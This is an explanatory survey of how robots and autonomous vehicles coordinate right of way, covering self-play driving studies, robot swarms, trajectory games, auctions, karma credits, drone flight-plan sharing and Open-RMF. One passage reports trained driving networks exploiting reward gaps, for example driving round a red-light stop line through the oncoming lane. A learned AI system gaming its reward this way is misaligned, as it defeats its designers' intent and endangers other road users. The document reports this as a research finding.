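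Gigaflow's drivers beat the best specialised systems on three standard driving tests (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax) without training on any of them. They had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes in nuPlan and 187 in 44,097 scenes in Waymax. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of the Waymax collisions to be both avoidable and the driver's fault. This is their own assessment, but they published videos of the failures.

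High scores on these tests don't show that a car can negotiate right of way, because simple scripted rules control much of the other traffic. *CaRL* (2025) also weakens the case that self-play was necessary. It reports a nuPlan score of 93.1 without self-play and with a thousandth of Gigaflow's data, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow.

Gigaflow's cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. But in that test, every road user ran the same network with its weights set for safety. The result shows how well cautious copies of one network avoid each other, and is little evidence of how well they would avoid other kinds of road users.

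### Robot dogs that pass on the right

Both of these driving studies took place in simulation. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, also tested their network on real four-legged robots. Each robot knew its own goal and had one forward-facing depth camera, whose images were reduced to 16 by 12 pixels for the network. The robots had no map and did not communicate.

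To train the navigation network, the researchers ran four simulated worlds with 96 robots in each. A detailed simulator computed the robots' motion and collisions. A much simpler model, which treated each robot as a moving point, computed how a small change in a robot's velocity would change its penalties. The training program could then adjust the network directly instead of finding better moves by trial and error. This approach matched the final reward of a standard trial-and-error method with 2% as many samples.

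The penalties covered straying from the velocity towards the goal, approaching obstacles, colliding, moving jerkily and taking too long. None of them mentioned a side. For example, one penalty for approaching something less than a metre away was

approach speed × (1 − distance)²

At 1 metre per second, this is 0.25 at a distance of half a metre and 0.64 at 20 centimetres. It is the same whether the obstacle is on the robot's left or right.

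When two groups met head-on, the robots moved to their right, including those at the back of each group. Robots also waited in open areas before entering a narrow passage, so that others could come out. In simulation, up to 96 robots left a round pen through two exits, and only one failed to get out in time. In a maze with up to 512 robots, fewer than 3% failed. With a network trained on a single robot, fewer robots in the same crowds finished and more fell over. Training with others clearly helped, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping right.

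The researchers then put the network on six real robots without further training and tested it in five places, including a forest, a cluttered room and a gap wide enough for one robot. On a narrow bridge, two teams of three approached from opposite ends, moved right and passed each other.

The evidence for the habit of moving right consists of videos and descriptions. Zhang and colleagues call the habit consistent but don't count how often robots went right or left. They only hypothesise that moving right reduces the risk of collisions and helps robots make progress, which would make the pattern stable.

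That would explain why the robots settled on one side, but not why they settled on the right side, since moving left should work equally well. Chance early in training could have decided it, as in the aisle example. Left-right asymmetry in the practice layouts could also have caused it, since in one of them 16 robots swapped places diagonally. Training the network many times, with some of the layouts mirrored, and counting how often the robots settle on each side would help to tell these explanations apart.

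### Meeting a stranger

Suppose one training run settles on passing right and another on passing left. Robots from the same run pass each other perfectly. When robots from different runs meet, both move towards the same wall and bump every time unless one adapts. More practice among copies would only strengthen both habits.

*SPACeR* (2025) lists the gap between self-taught and human driving among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) warns that a single model controlling many vehicles often adapts too closely to its own behaviour.

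The cars that Sisask and colleagues trained had this problem. The researchers hope to use their network in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained it on a detailed map of the city. Their reward did not penalise crossing a stop line, because most of these lines in Tartu mean "give way", and they couldn't find a general method for a program to check whether a car had done so.

The researchers then staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but in 59% of the meetings the car on the main road gave way, the opposite of what the law requires. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the network, the outcome changed in only one meeting. The cars had learned a way to settle who went first that apparently didn't depend on the stop lines.

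A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait. The self-taught car might still brake in time if the human didn't, but testing two copies against each other can't show whether it would. In the CARLA test, the cars faced unfamiliar traffic. When one tried to overtake while another approached, the two sometimes braked and then stood facing each other because neither made room. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the network relied too heavily on others to cooperate.

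Some of its other habits exploited gaps in the reward. The simulator penalised cars for driving over the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the crossing. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers watched, the car drove round the line through the oncoming lane.

On CARLA's standard routes, the two networks tested had driving scores of about 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's network and had much less training, so this isn't a fair test of self-play itself. It does show that copying the general method isn't enough to reproduce Gigaflow's results.

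### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested a self-taught driver among human road users in 10,000 recorded street scenes. The other road users repeated what they had done in real life and couldn't react to the test car, so some collisions were unavoidable, such as when a car drove into it from behind. The researchers therefore separately counted the collisions that the test car caused.

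Drivers trained by self-play alone collided in 1.0% of cases when driving among copies of themselves and in 2.7% among recorded people. They were at fault in 2.1%. Their reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, so it contained no information about how people drive.

The remedy was to give training a slight preference for human choices. The researchers first trained a network to imitate a small amount of human driving. They then ran self-play with an added penalty for departing from the imitator's choices:

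total loss = usual training loss + *λ* × *D*(imitator, driver)

Here *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two networks' probabilities differ. Suppose the imitator would move right 90% of the time. A driver that moves right half the time has a *D* of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. For a driver that moves right only 10% of the time, *D* is about 1.76.

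With 30 minutes of human driving data, the rate of at-fault collisions among recorded people fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. A leading imitation system trained on 52 days of driving had a rate of 1.6%. The aisle example suggests why so little data could be enough. Self-play strengthens whichever convention has a small lead, so the human data may only need to provide that lead.

The cars improved mostly in how they treated others. But they left the road more often, in 1.4% of cases instead of 0.6%, so the share of trips they completed without any accident hardly changed, going from 96.7% to 96.8%. With 30 hours of human driving, that share rose to 97.6%.

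Training with varied partners may also help, which is one purpose of Gigaflow's random weights. But Gigaflow's cautious and reckless drivers are the same network with different settings, so they may share conventions that an outside driver would not know.

### When a shared habit is a poor one

Even without strangers, robots can get stuck with a habit that serves them badly. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms* (2020), Hahn, Phan and colleagues studied ten simulated prey animals chased by a predator around a square area. Each animal gained 1 point for every step it survived and lost 1,000 when it was caught. Several animals nearby could distract the predator, so the prey learned that they scored higher by staying in a swarm.

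The researchers then replaced some of the learners with animals that fled from the predator and ignored the others. The table shows the average number of steps an animal survived.

| Animals that flee alone | Survival of those that flee | Survival of those that swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 517 |
| 1 | 415 | 561 |
| 2 | 476 | 590 |
| 3 | 530 | 611 |
| 6 | 642 | 614 |
| 7 | 619 | 610 |
| 8 | 575 | 598 |
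| 10 | 183 | – |

When all ten swarm, an animal that leaves by itself survives 415 steps instead of 517, so none has a reason to leave and the swarm is a Nash equilibrium. Two animals that left together would also do worse, and the leavers would do better than before only if three left at once. Yet if six fled, all ten would survive at least 614 steps. Hahn and colleagues describe this as pressure on individuals to join the swarm, even when swarming isn't best for anyone.

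In another equilibrium, seven animals flee and three swarm, and every animal does better than in the full swarm. Training could never have reached it, because only one animal learned and the program copied its network to the other nine after each round, so all ten always behaved alike.

The result depends on the space available. In an area four times as large, a group that only fled did clearly better than a group that only swarmed. The study also compared just two fixed behaviours, and an animal free to learn a third might have found a way out of the swarm.

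Avoidance habits could trap robots in the same way, like the two robots that kept driving anticlockwise on the ring-shaped track. A designer can break such a habit by changing all the robots at once, or by restarting training and comparing the results.

### A central system that learns the order

In 2026, researchers at MIT and the warehouse-automation company Symbotic worked on a central system that learns which warehouse robots should have priority, instead of each robot learning separately from its own reward. In planning by priority, a program finds a route for the first robot on a list, then a route for the second that avoids the first robot's route, and so on. The order matters a great deal because robots near the bottom have to fit in around all the robots above them.

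Suppose robot A needs 10 seconds to get through a narrow aisle, and three robots at the other end need 14 seconds to drive through in single file. The three wait a total of 30 seconds if A goes first, while A waits only 14 if they do. A central system has information about the whole queue, unlike the robots in Zuluaga's corridor contests. It can also choose a different order next time, whereas robots that have learned to keep right will do so even when that holds up a queue.

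When a central system assigns routes, the robots don't have to develop a convention, and none can gain by pushing as long as they all follow their routes. The system must be able to locate and command every robot, which is possible in a warehouse with a single operator but not on a public road or in a lobby where robots arrive from outside.

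## Robots with different owners, 2018 to 2026

When the robots in a building or airspace belong to different companies, no single designer can write all their rewards. Each company can still program its own robots to predict what the others will do. The companies can also agree on payments for giving way, or use a shared service that keeps their routes apart.

### Planning a path while the other robot plans too

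A robot can treat an encounter as a *trajectory game*, in which every robot chooses a whole path and each robot's cost depends on all the paths. Robot *i* has the cost

*Jᵢ* = ∫ *gᵢ*(*t*, *x*, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) d*t*, from time 0 to *T*

where *x* is the positions and speeds of all the robots at time *t*, and each *u* is one robot's steering and acceleration. The function *gᵢ* adds up what robot *i* dislikes at each moment, such as using energy or being close to another robot. A solver searches for paths that form a Nash equilibrium, so that no robot gains by changing its own path alone.

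Suppose robots A and B approach each other head-on, and each would like 1 metre between their lines of travel. A moves *a* metres to its right and B moves *b* metres to its right. Their costs are

*J*ᴬ = *a*² + (1 − *a* − *b*)² and *J*ᴮ = *b*² + (1 − *a* − *b*)²

The first term is the effort of moving over, and the second is the penalty for passing too close. A's cost is lowest when *a* = (1 − *b*)/2, and B's when *b* = (1 − *a*)/2. Both conditions hold only when each robot moves a third of a metre, which gives a total cost of 0.44. The total would be 0.40 if each moved 0.4 metres, but each robot moves less than that because its own cost does not include the benefit to the other.

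This game is easy because the costs are quadratic, so the best replies are straight-line formulas. Real robots turn, accelerate and avoid walls, and their games have no such simple solution. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, solve a series of simple games instead:

1. Start with a guess at every robot's strategy and simulate the paths that result.
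2. Near those paths, replace the equations of motion with linear ones and the costs with quadratic ones.
3. Solve this simpler game exactly, working backwards from the end. The solution tells each robot what to do and how to correct its controls if anyone strays from the expected path.
4. Move the old strategies a small step towards the new ones.
5. Repeat until the paths stop changing.

The steps must be small because the approximation is accurate only near the current paths. When a single robot plans alone, the program can choose a step size by checking that the cost has fallen. That check doesn't work in a game, since one robot's cost may fall while another's rises. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore cannot guarantee that the method will finish. If it does, it returns an equilibrium of the last simplified game, which usually resembles an equilibrium of the real game but may not be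 one.

A test of the method simulated three people changing places in a narrow hallway. Of 500 random starting guesses, 6 did not settle on a solution and had to be replaced. Another 5 led to unusual solutions in which people came within half a metre of each other, although the aim was to stay a metre apart. The other solutions fell into three groups, which differed in who made room for whom.

The researchers also ran the method on a wheeled robot crossing a room with two people in it. The robot recalculated its plan every quarter of a second, taking less than 50 milliseconds each time. When one person turned sharply, the robot changed course to keep its distance. The test demonstrated the method's speed on real hardware. Cameras around the room supplied everyone's position, but the robot had to guess what the people wanted.

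### When the robots plan for different outcomes

The corridor game has a second equilibrium in which both robots move a third of a metre to their left. Neither side is better for either robot, so the solver's starting guess determines which equilibrium it finds. If A plans to pass on the right and B on the left, no gap opens between their paths. Each then has a cost of 1.11 instead of 0.22, even though each is following an equilibrium plan.

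More robots usually mean more equilibria. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) found two equilibria for a pair of simulated players whose paths cross, and eight for three players. In the two-player case, the player that goes first does slightly better by its own objective, so each prefers a different equilibrium. In six of the three-player equilibria, one for each possible order, the players cross one after another. In the other two, they all swerve around one another in a circle, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

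Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, measured what happens when robots choose differently. Their planner builds up joint paths step by step and, for each, runs a second search to check whether any robot could do better alone. It discards the paths that fail this check and returns the equilibrium with the lowest score on an overall objective. For two robots at a crossing, the objective was

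*J* = *αJ*¹ + (1 − *α*)*J*²

Robot 1 went first when *α* was 0.5 or more, and robot 2 went first when it was lower. The robots agree on the order if their owners agree on *α*, but two competing owners would argue about its value.

When the simulated robots committed to paths from different equilibria, they collided in most tests. The researchers hoped to give the robots more chances to avoid each other by letting each one recalculate at every step, using the equilibrium that was best for itself. Almost all scenarios still ended in a collision because each robot kept assuming that the other would accept the order it preferred. Computation took under 5 seconds for two-robot problems but several minutes for some three-robot problems.

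*Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025) reports that, in simulated narrow corridors, robots that treated the others as if they were standing still always deadlocked. In the paper's own method, the robots form preferences about the order of passage. A small bias in those preferences avoided the orders in which one particular robot had to wait for both others.

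Peters and colleagues have the robot work out which equilibrium the others are following. It starts with many candidate equilibria, predicts the others' next movement under each, and gives more weight to those with more accurate predictions. Suppose "pass right" and "pass left" start at 50% each. The robot predicts that the other player will move 10 centimetres right under the first and 10 centimetres left under the second, and the player moves 5 centimetres right. If prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, "pass right" rises to 73%. A second observation with the same errors would raise it to 88%.

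In 100 simulations with three players, the robot that made such inferences lowered everyone's costs compared with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. With five players, the robot's improvement was larger, but each round of planning took 3.2 seconds on average, far too long for a robot that has to act ten times a second.

The simulated people in these tests had already agreed among themselves, so the robot only had to follow. If two companies' robots both tried to follow, each might switch to the other's side at the same time, and then both might switch back. A robot that never adapts could also exploit one that does, just as a robot that never swerves can leave all the avoiding to one that runs ORCA.

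Recent methods try to have the robots settle on an equilibrium themselves. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) includes a case in which two vehicles in a tight space choose among several equilibria, but it assumes that each vehicle knows the other's destination, which a delivery company might not want to reveal. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (2025) instead has the agents bid and trade to agree on one equilibrium.

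### How much selfish driving costs

Even if the robots settle on the same equilibrium, it may be a poor one. In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) used the price of anarchy for costs, where 1 means no loss, to calculate how poor it can be for cars.

Each car in the model chooses a complete trajectory at the start and sticks to it. The car's cost has two parts. The *personal* cost depends only on its own trajectory and includes travel time and hard braking. The *proximity* cost rises as other cars come closer, with a collision as the extreme case.

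Zanardi and colleagues calculate a bound by dividing the road into small cells at each moment in time. A car occupies the cells under it and, at several further levels, the cells within a certain distance. When two cars drive close together, their surrounding areas overlap, and the shared cells have a higher cost for both. This makes driving a *congestion game*, in which the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. The cells are like the crowded warehouse aisle, except that each cell exists for only a moment.

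When the price of a cell rises in proportion to the number of cars using it, their formula simplifies to

price of anarchy ≤ (5 + 3*α*) / (2 + 3*α*)

Here *α* is the largest number for which every car's personal cost is at least *α* times its proximity cost, in every equilibrium and every best outcome. If personal costs may be negligible, *α* is 0 and the bound is 2.5. It falls to 1.6 when *α* is 1 and to 1.09 when *α* is 10. The bound also depends on how strongly drivers react to crowding. If the price of a cell rises with the square of the number of cars, the bound is about 9.6 when *α* is 0.

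The researchers then trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning at an intersection and a highway merge. In some runs, each car learned from its own reward, and in others a single network controlled all the cars for the good of the group. The table shows the total cost of the worst selfish result divided by that of the best result found.

| Number of cars | Intersection | Merge |
|---|---|---|
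| 2 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.27 |

Training the selfish cars several times produced different "driving cultures", in which the cars crossed in different orders. None was more than 41% worse than the best result. Zanardi and colleagues acknowledge that the true figures may be higher, because the five to ten successful training runs in each setting could easily have missed the worst equilibrium. The trained cars also reacted to one another as they drove, which the proof does not cover.

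The ratios also look smaller because they count the whole trip. Suppose two trips take 40 seconds in total on an empty road, and the best order at a crossing adds 2 seconds of waiting while the worst adds 10. The price of anarchy is 50/42, or 1.19, although the worst order causes five times as much delay as the best.

The loss stays small in this model because both cars' objectives favor staying apart, so a car that keeps its distance for its own benefit also helps the other. At the wide doorway in the opening section, by contrast, the robot that pushed gained an item at the other's expense, and the price of anarchy was 3.

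This protection disappears if only one robot gives weight to close passes. In the corridor game, suppose A is a heavy robot that gives them no weight. A drives straight on, and B moves half a metre. The total cost is 0.50, compared with a best possible 0.33, so the price of anarchy rises from 1.11 to 1.5. If A still gives close passes no weight and B gives them ten times as much as before, perhaps because it is fragile, the ratio is 1.9. If both robots gave them ten times as much weight, it would be only 1.02.

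The protection also fails when an owner gains from a rival's delay, as with the swarms that learned to obstruct each other. The proof assumes that cars commit to their trajectories, so it doesn't cover a car that drives aggressively because it expects the other to brake. It also doesn't cover robots that crash because they follow different equilibria.

Even when no one behaves recklessly, the robot with the less urgent task may go first. At an ordinary crossing, either order can be an equilibrium, including one in which a robot carrying urgent medicine waits for one carrying a sandwich. An outsider can't easily tell which robot is in a hurry, and each owner has an incentive to claim that theirs is.

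### An auction for the order of passage

Robots can reveal their urgency by paying to go first. *SOCIALMAPF* (Chandra, Maligi and colleagues, 2022) builds an auction for this into multi-agent path finding. It uses an example to show why ordinary planners fail when agents keep their intentions private. Two agents head for the same square of a grid, and each can move one, two or three squares at a time. Four of the nine combinations end in a collision. A planner without access to their real step sizes assumes that both move three squares, since that looks fastest, and they collide.

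In Chandra and colleagues' scheme, each robot approaches its goal one step at a time. If two or more want the same square and none can use another, they bid for the order of passage. The highest bidder goes first, the second-highest goes second, and so on. Each turn has a value *αᵧ* that falls with the time the robot takes to reach its goal. The robot on turn *q* pays

*b*₍q₊₁₎ × (*α*₍q₎ − *α*₍q₊₁₎) + *b*₍q₊₂₎ × (*α*₍q₊₁₎ − *α*₍q₊₂₎) + …

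where *b*₍q₊₁₎ is the bid of the next robot in line. The last robot pays nothing.

Suppose three robots meet at a crossing. A robot gets the full value it places on crossing if it goes first, half of that value if it goes second, and a quarter if it goes third. Each robot bids its true full value.

| Robot | True value and bid | Turn | Value received | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
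| A | 8 | First | 8.00 | 3.25 | 4.75 |
| B | 5 | Second | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| C | 3 | Third | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A's payment equals the loss it causes the others. Without A, B would have gone first and received 5 instead of 2.50, and C would have gone second and received 1.50 instead of 0.75. These losses add up to 3.25.

No robot can gain by lying. If B bid 9 to go first, it would receive 5 but pay 4.75, for a net gain of 0.25 instead of 1.75. If it bid 2 and went last, it would receive 1.25 and pay nothing, which is also worse. A could bid 100 without changing anything, because its payment depends only on the other bids. The robots therefore don't have to guess what the others will do.

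Chandra and colleagues report that optimal search-based planners led to collisions and longer trips in simulations with private incentives, while the auctions reduced the time robots took to reach their goals. Their robots bid in an assumed "digital currency", so the experiments didn't test whether owners would pay real money or how robots would make payments as they approached each other.

The proof of honesty applies to individual robots, but a company may own several. Suppose A and B belong to the same fleet. If B bids 3.01 instead of 5, it still goes second and pays the same, but A's payment drops from 3.25 to about 2.26, so the fleet saves nearly one unit by lying. The money also has to leave the group, because if C received A's payment as compensation for waiting, C could raise its bid to increase that payment.

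A bid depends on the owner's wealth as well as the urgency of the trip, so a large delivery company could outbid a small charity at every crossing, even if the charity was carrying medicine. A robot with a limited budget also has to save money for later crossings, so bidding its true value now may no longer be its best choice.

### Earning the right of way by waiting

A karma scheme avoids some of these problems by using credits that robots can earn only by giving way and cannot buy with money. Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*. Agents that meet at a crossing bid from their credit balances. In a simple version, the higher bidder goes first and gives the credits it bid to the agent that waits.

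Suppose robots A and B each start with 10 credits. At their first meeting, A has an urgent delivery, so waiting would cost A 5 but B only 1. A bids 4 credits and B bids 1, so A goes first and pays B 4 credits, leaving A with 6 and B with 14. At their next meeting, B is in a hurry. B bids 4 and A bids 1, so B goes first and pays A 4 credits, which returns both to 10.

Each robot has waited once, when waiting cost it only 1, so the total cost of the two meetings is 2. If they had tossed a coin each time, the expected cost would have been 3 per meeting, or 6 in total. A could have bid high at the second meeting too, but it would have spent credits to avoid a cost of 1 when it might later need them to avoid a cost of 5.

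In this scheme, unlike in the auction, a robot's best bid depends on how much others are likely to bid and how urgent its own future trips may be. Censi and colleagues therefore computed Nash equilibria for a population of self-interested agents, and found that the outcomes were very close to those of a central controller designed to get the best result for everyone.

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, in *A Self-Contained Karma Economy for the Dynamic Allocation of Common Resources*, proved that a stable pattern of bidding exists in a large population whose members meet at random. In their numerical results, allocations were efficient and fair when agents cared enough about the future. Some problems appeared when agents differed, and redistributing credits partly remedied them. Both studies used mathematical models and numerical calculations, and neither tested robots at a crossing.

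Karma protects small companies from being outbid with money, but it doesn't account for robots whose work is always more important. An ambulance robot that is in a hurry on every trip would soon run out of credits, since it never earns any by waiting. A designer could give it a regular allowance, but then someone would have to decide which robots deserve one, and every owner would apply.

A robot that will leave the building tomorrow has no reason to save credits, so it will bid everything today. False identities are a bigger danger. If each new robot starts with 10 credits, an owner can re-register a robot under another name whenever its balance reaches zero. Two robots from one fleet could also stage a meeting and bid high to move credits from one to the other. The scheme could prevent such transfers by sharing each payment among all registered robots, but then an owner would profit from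 registering robots that don't exist.

Both schemes also need enforcement. A robot that loses the auction can still drive into the crossing and rely on the winner to brake. Someone must record which robot went first, identify it and impose a penalty larger than its gain. A landlord could ban repeat offenders from a building's lifts, but it is less clear who would have the authority to penalise robots on a public pavement.

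### Buying and selling information in a swarm

Keeping accounts is harder for swarm robots because they often can't reach a central server. Kaminka and Douchan cite a study of mixed-owner swarms, *A Blockchain-Based Information Market to Incentivise Cooperation in Swarms of Self-Interested Robots*, by Van Calck and colleagues (2023). Its foraging robots earn money for what they collect and buy and sell information that helps them find their way. They record the sales on a *blockchain*, a shared ledger that many computers keep so that no single owner controls it.

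A robot in this market has a reason to help a competitor because it gets paid to. But it also has a reason to sell false information, which takes no effort to invent and may send a rival to the wrong place. Van Calck and colleagues tested protections that combine information from several robots and pay sellers less when their information disagrees with the rest. If three robots say the nest is to the north and one says it is to the south, the one that disagrees is probably lying or mistaken, and it loses money.

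This protection assumes that most sellers are honest and independent. One owner with three lying robots could outvote two honest robots, so false identities are also a threat here. The experiments were simulations of foraging in which robots traded information about where to go. A similar market might reward robots for making room, but a buyer would need proof that the other robot had moved aside for it.

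### Drones that file their flights in advance

Competing drone companies already share airspace by comparing flight plans before take-off, a practice called *strategic deconfliction*. It resembles the protocols that designers agree on in advance, but the rules come from an aviation regulator and a standards body, ASTM International. ASTM's standard F3548 covers how the companies' traffic services exchange plans.

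An operator files each flight through a service supplier, which may be another company or the operator's own software. The supplier prepares an *operational intent*, a set of airspace blocks, each with a start and end time. For instance, a drone might reserve a corridor 60 metres wide between two streets from 10:00 to 10:03, and the next stretch from 10:02 to 10:05.

The suppliers use a shared directory that records which supplier has a flight in which area, rather than sending their plans to a central planner. Before filing a plan, a supplier checks the directory to see who else is planning to fly in the same area and gets the details directly from those suppliers. It then checks for conflicts itself. Its filing must include a code for the current version of every nearby plan. If any code is missing or out of date, the directory rejects the filing, and the supplier has to fetch the new details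 and check again.

The directory checks that a supplier has obtained the other flight plans, which prevents two companies from reserving the same space because each was unaware of the other. But it doesn't calculate whether the flights conflict, so a supplier with faulty or dishonest software could still file a conflicting flight. The system therefore relies on testing suppliers before they join and on the regulator's power to remove them.

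When flights have equal priority, the one that filed first normally keeps its space. The later operator has to choose another route or time, or stay on the ground. A higher-priority flight, such as an emergency flight, can claim space that a lower-priority flight has already reserved, and the lower-priority operator then has to change its plan. If a drone leaves its reserved space in the air, its supplier must tell the other suppliers whose flights it may affect.

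In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that it had authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace around Dallas without people watching the drones from the ground. The companies use traffic services to keep their drones apart. Unlike the crossing auctions and karma schemes, this is a commercial operation with real aircraft. The approval is evidence that the FAA considered the arrangement safe enough for these operators, but not of how much delay the system causes or how evenly the companies share that delay.

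The FAA approved those operators individually. In August 2025 it proposed general rules for flying drones beyond the operator's sight (Part 108) and for companies that provide data services such as strategic deconfliction (Part 146). The rules would replace much of the case-by-case approval and give the FAA direct oversight of those companies.

Giving priority to whoever files first is a simple rule that every operator can check, but it favours businesses that can plan ahead. Suppose one company schedules a pharmacy delivery on Monday for 10:00 on Friday. Another company, which receives a hot food order at 9:50 on Friday and needs the same corridor, has to wait or fly around, even if a one-minute delay would hardly matter to the pharmacy. The standard lets operators file up to 30 days ahead, so the advantage can be large.

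An operator can also reserve more space than it needs. If a drone uses a corridor for three minutes and its operator reserves it for ten, the drone gains a margin against wind and delays, but other companies lose seven minutes. This may rarely matter with two companies and a few drones. On a busy route, each operator would have a reason to reserve early and for longer than it needs, much like the robots pushing at the wide doorway. Charging for reserved space or limiting unused reservations would discourage this.

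The method also covers only aircraft whose operators take part. A helicopter whose operator has filed nothing in the system can still cross a drone's path, so drones need another way to detect and avoid it.

### Fleets that negotiate inside a building

Open-RMF (Open Robotics Middleware Framework) is free software that lets robots from different manufacturers share a building. Much of its early development was for hospitals in Singapore, where robots carrying meals, medicine and linen may need to use the same corridors and lifts.

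According to the Open-RMF documentation, every fleet manager reports its robots' expected routes, with times, to a shared traffic schedule, and updates them when a robot is late or changes its route. When the schedule detects a future conflict, it notifies the fleets involved. Each fleet then proposes the route it prefers, and the others respond with routes that would fit around it. A separate program, called the judge, picks one of the resulting combinations.

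Suppose a meal robot and a linen robot are about to enter a narrow corridor from opposite ends. If the meal robot goes first, the linen robot arrives 12 seconds late. If the linen robot goes first, the meal robot arrives 20 seconds late, because it has to back into a side room. A judge that comes with the software picks the combination with the smallest total delay, so the meal robot goes first.

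The building's operator can install a different judge, such as the one suggested in the documentation, which always favours the robot with an emergency task. That robot can then put a conflicting route on the schedule to force a negotiation it will win.

A fleet that can't plan a route around another fleet's proposal can reject it, and a fleet that finds no workable route can forfeit. If no combination of routes works, the negotiation ends without an agreed plan. The robots then depend on their own sensors to stop in time, and they may be stuck facing each other in a corridor until a new plan or a person frees them.

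In the corridor example, the linen fleet could claim that waiting would delay its robot by 25 seconds instead of 12, and the judge would then send that robot through first. The method doesn't make honest reporting the best strategy, because the winner isn't penalised for the delay it causes. This is harmless if a hospital controls all the fleets, but it matters if they belong to contractors who are paid by the delivery. Minimising total delay can also put the same fleet last every time, if its robots are always the quickest to move out of the way.

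Open-RMF has been used with physical robots, so it has had a harder test than the auctions described above. Its use in a real building shows that fleets can exchange plans, but not that they share delays fairly. An operator could check this by measuring how much longer each fleet's trips take than the same trips in an empty building.

Some manufacturers let Open-RMF choose their robots' routes, others only let it pause and restart the robots, and a third group only reports where the robots are going. Other fleets must always work around the robots in this third group, so the manufacturers that cooperate least get the right of way. The documentation advises against having more than one such fleet in a shared space, because two fleets that never give way are likely to deadlock.
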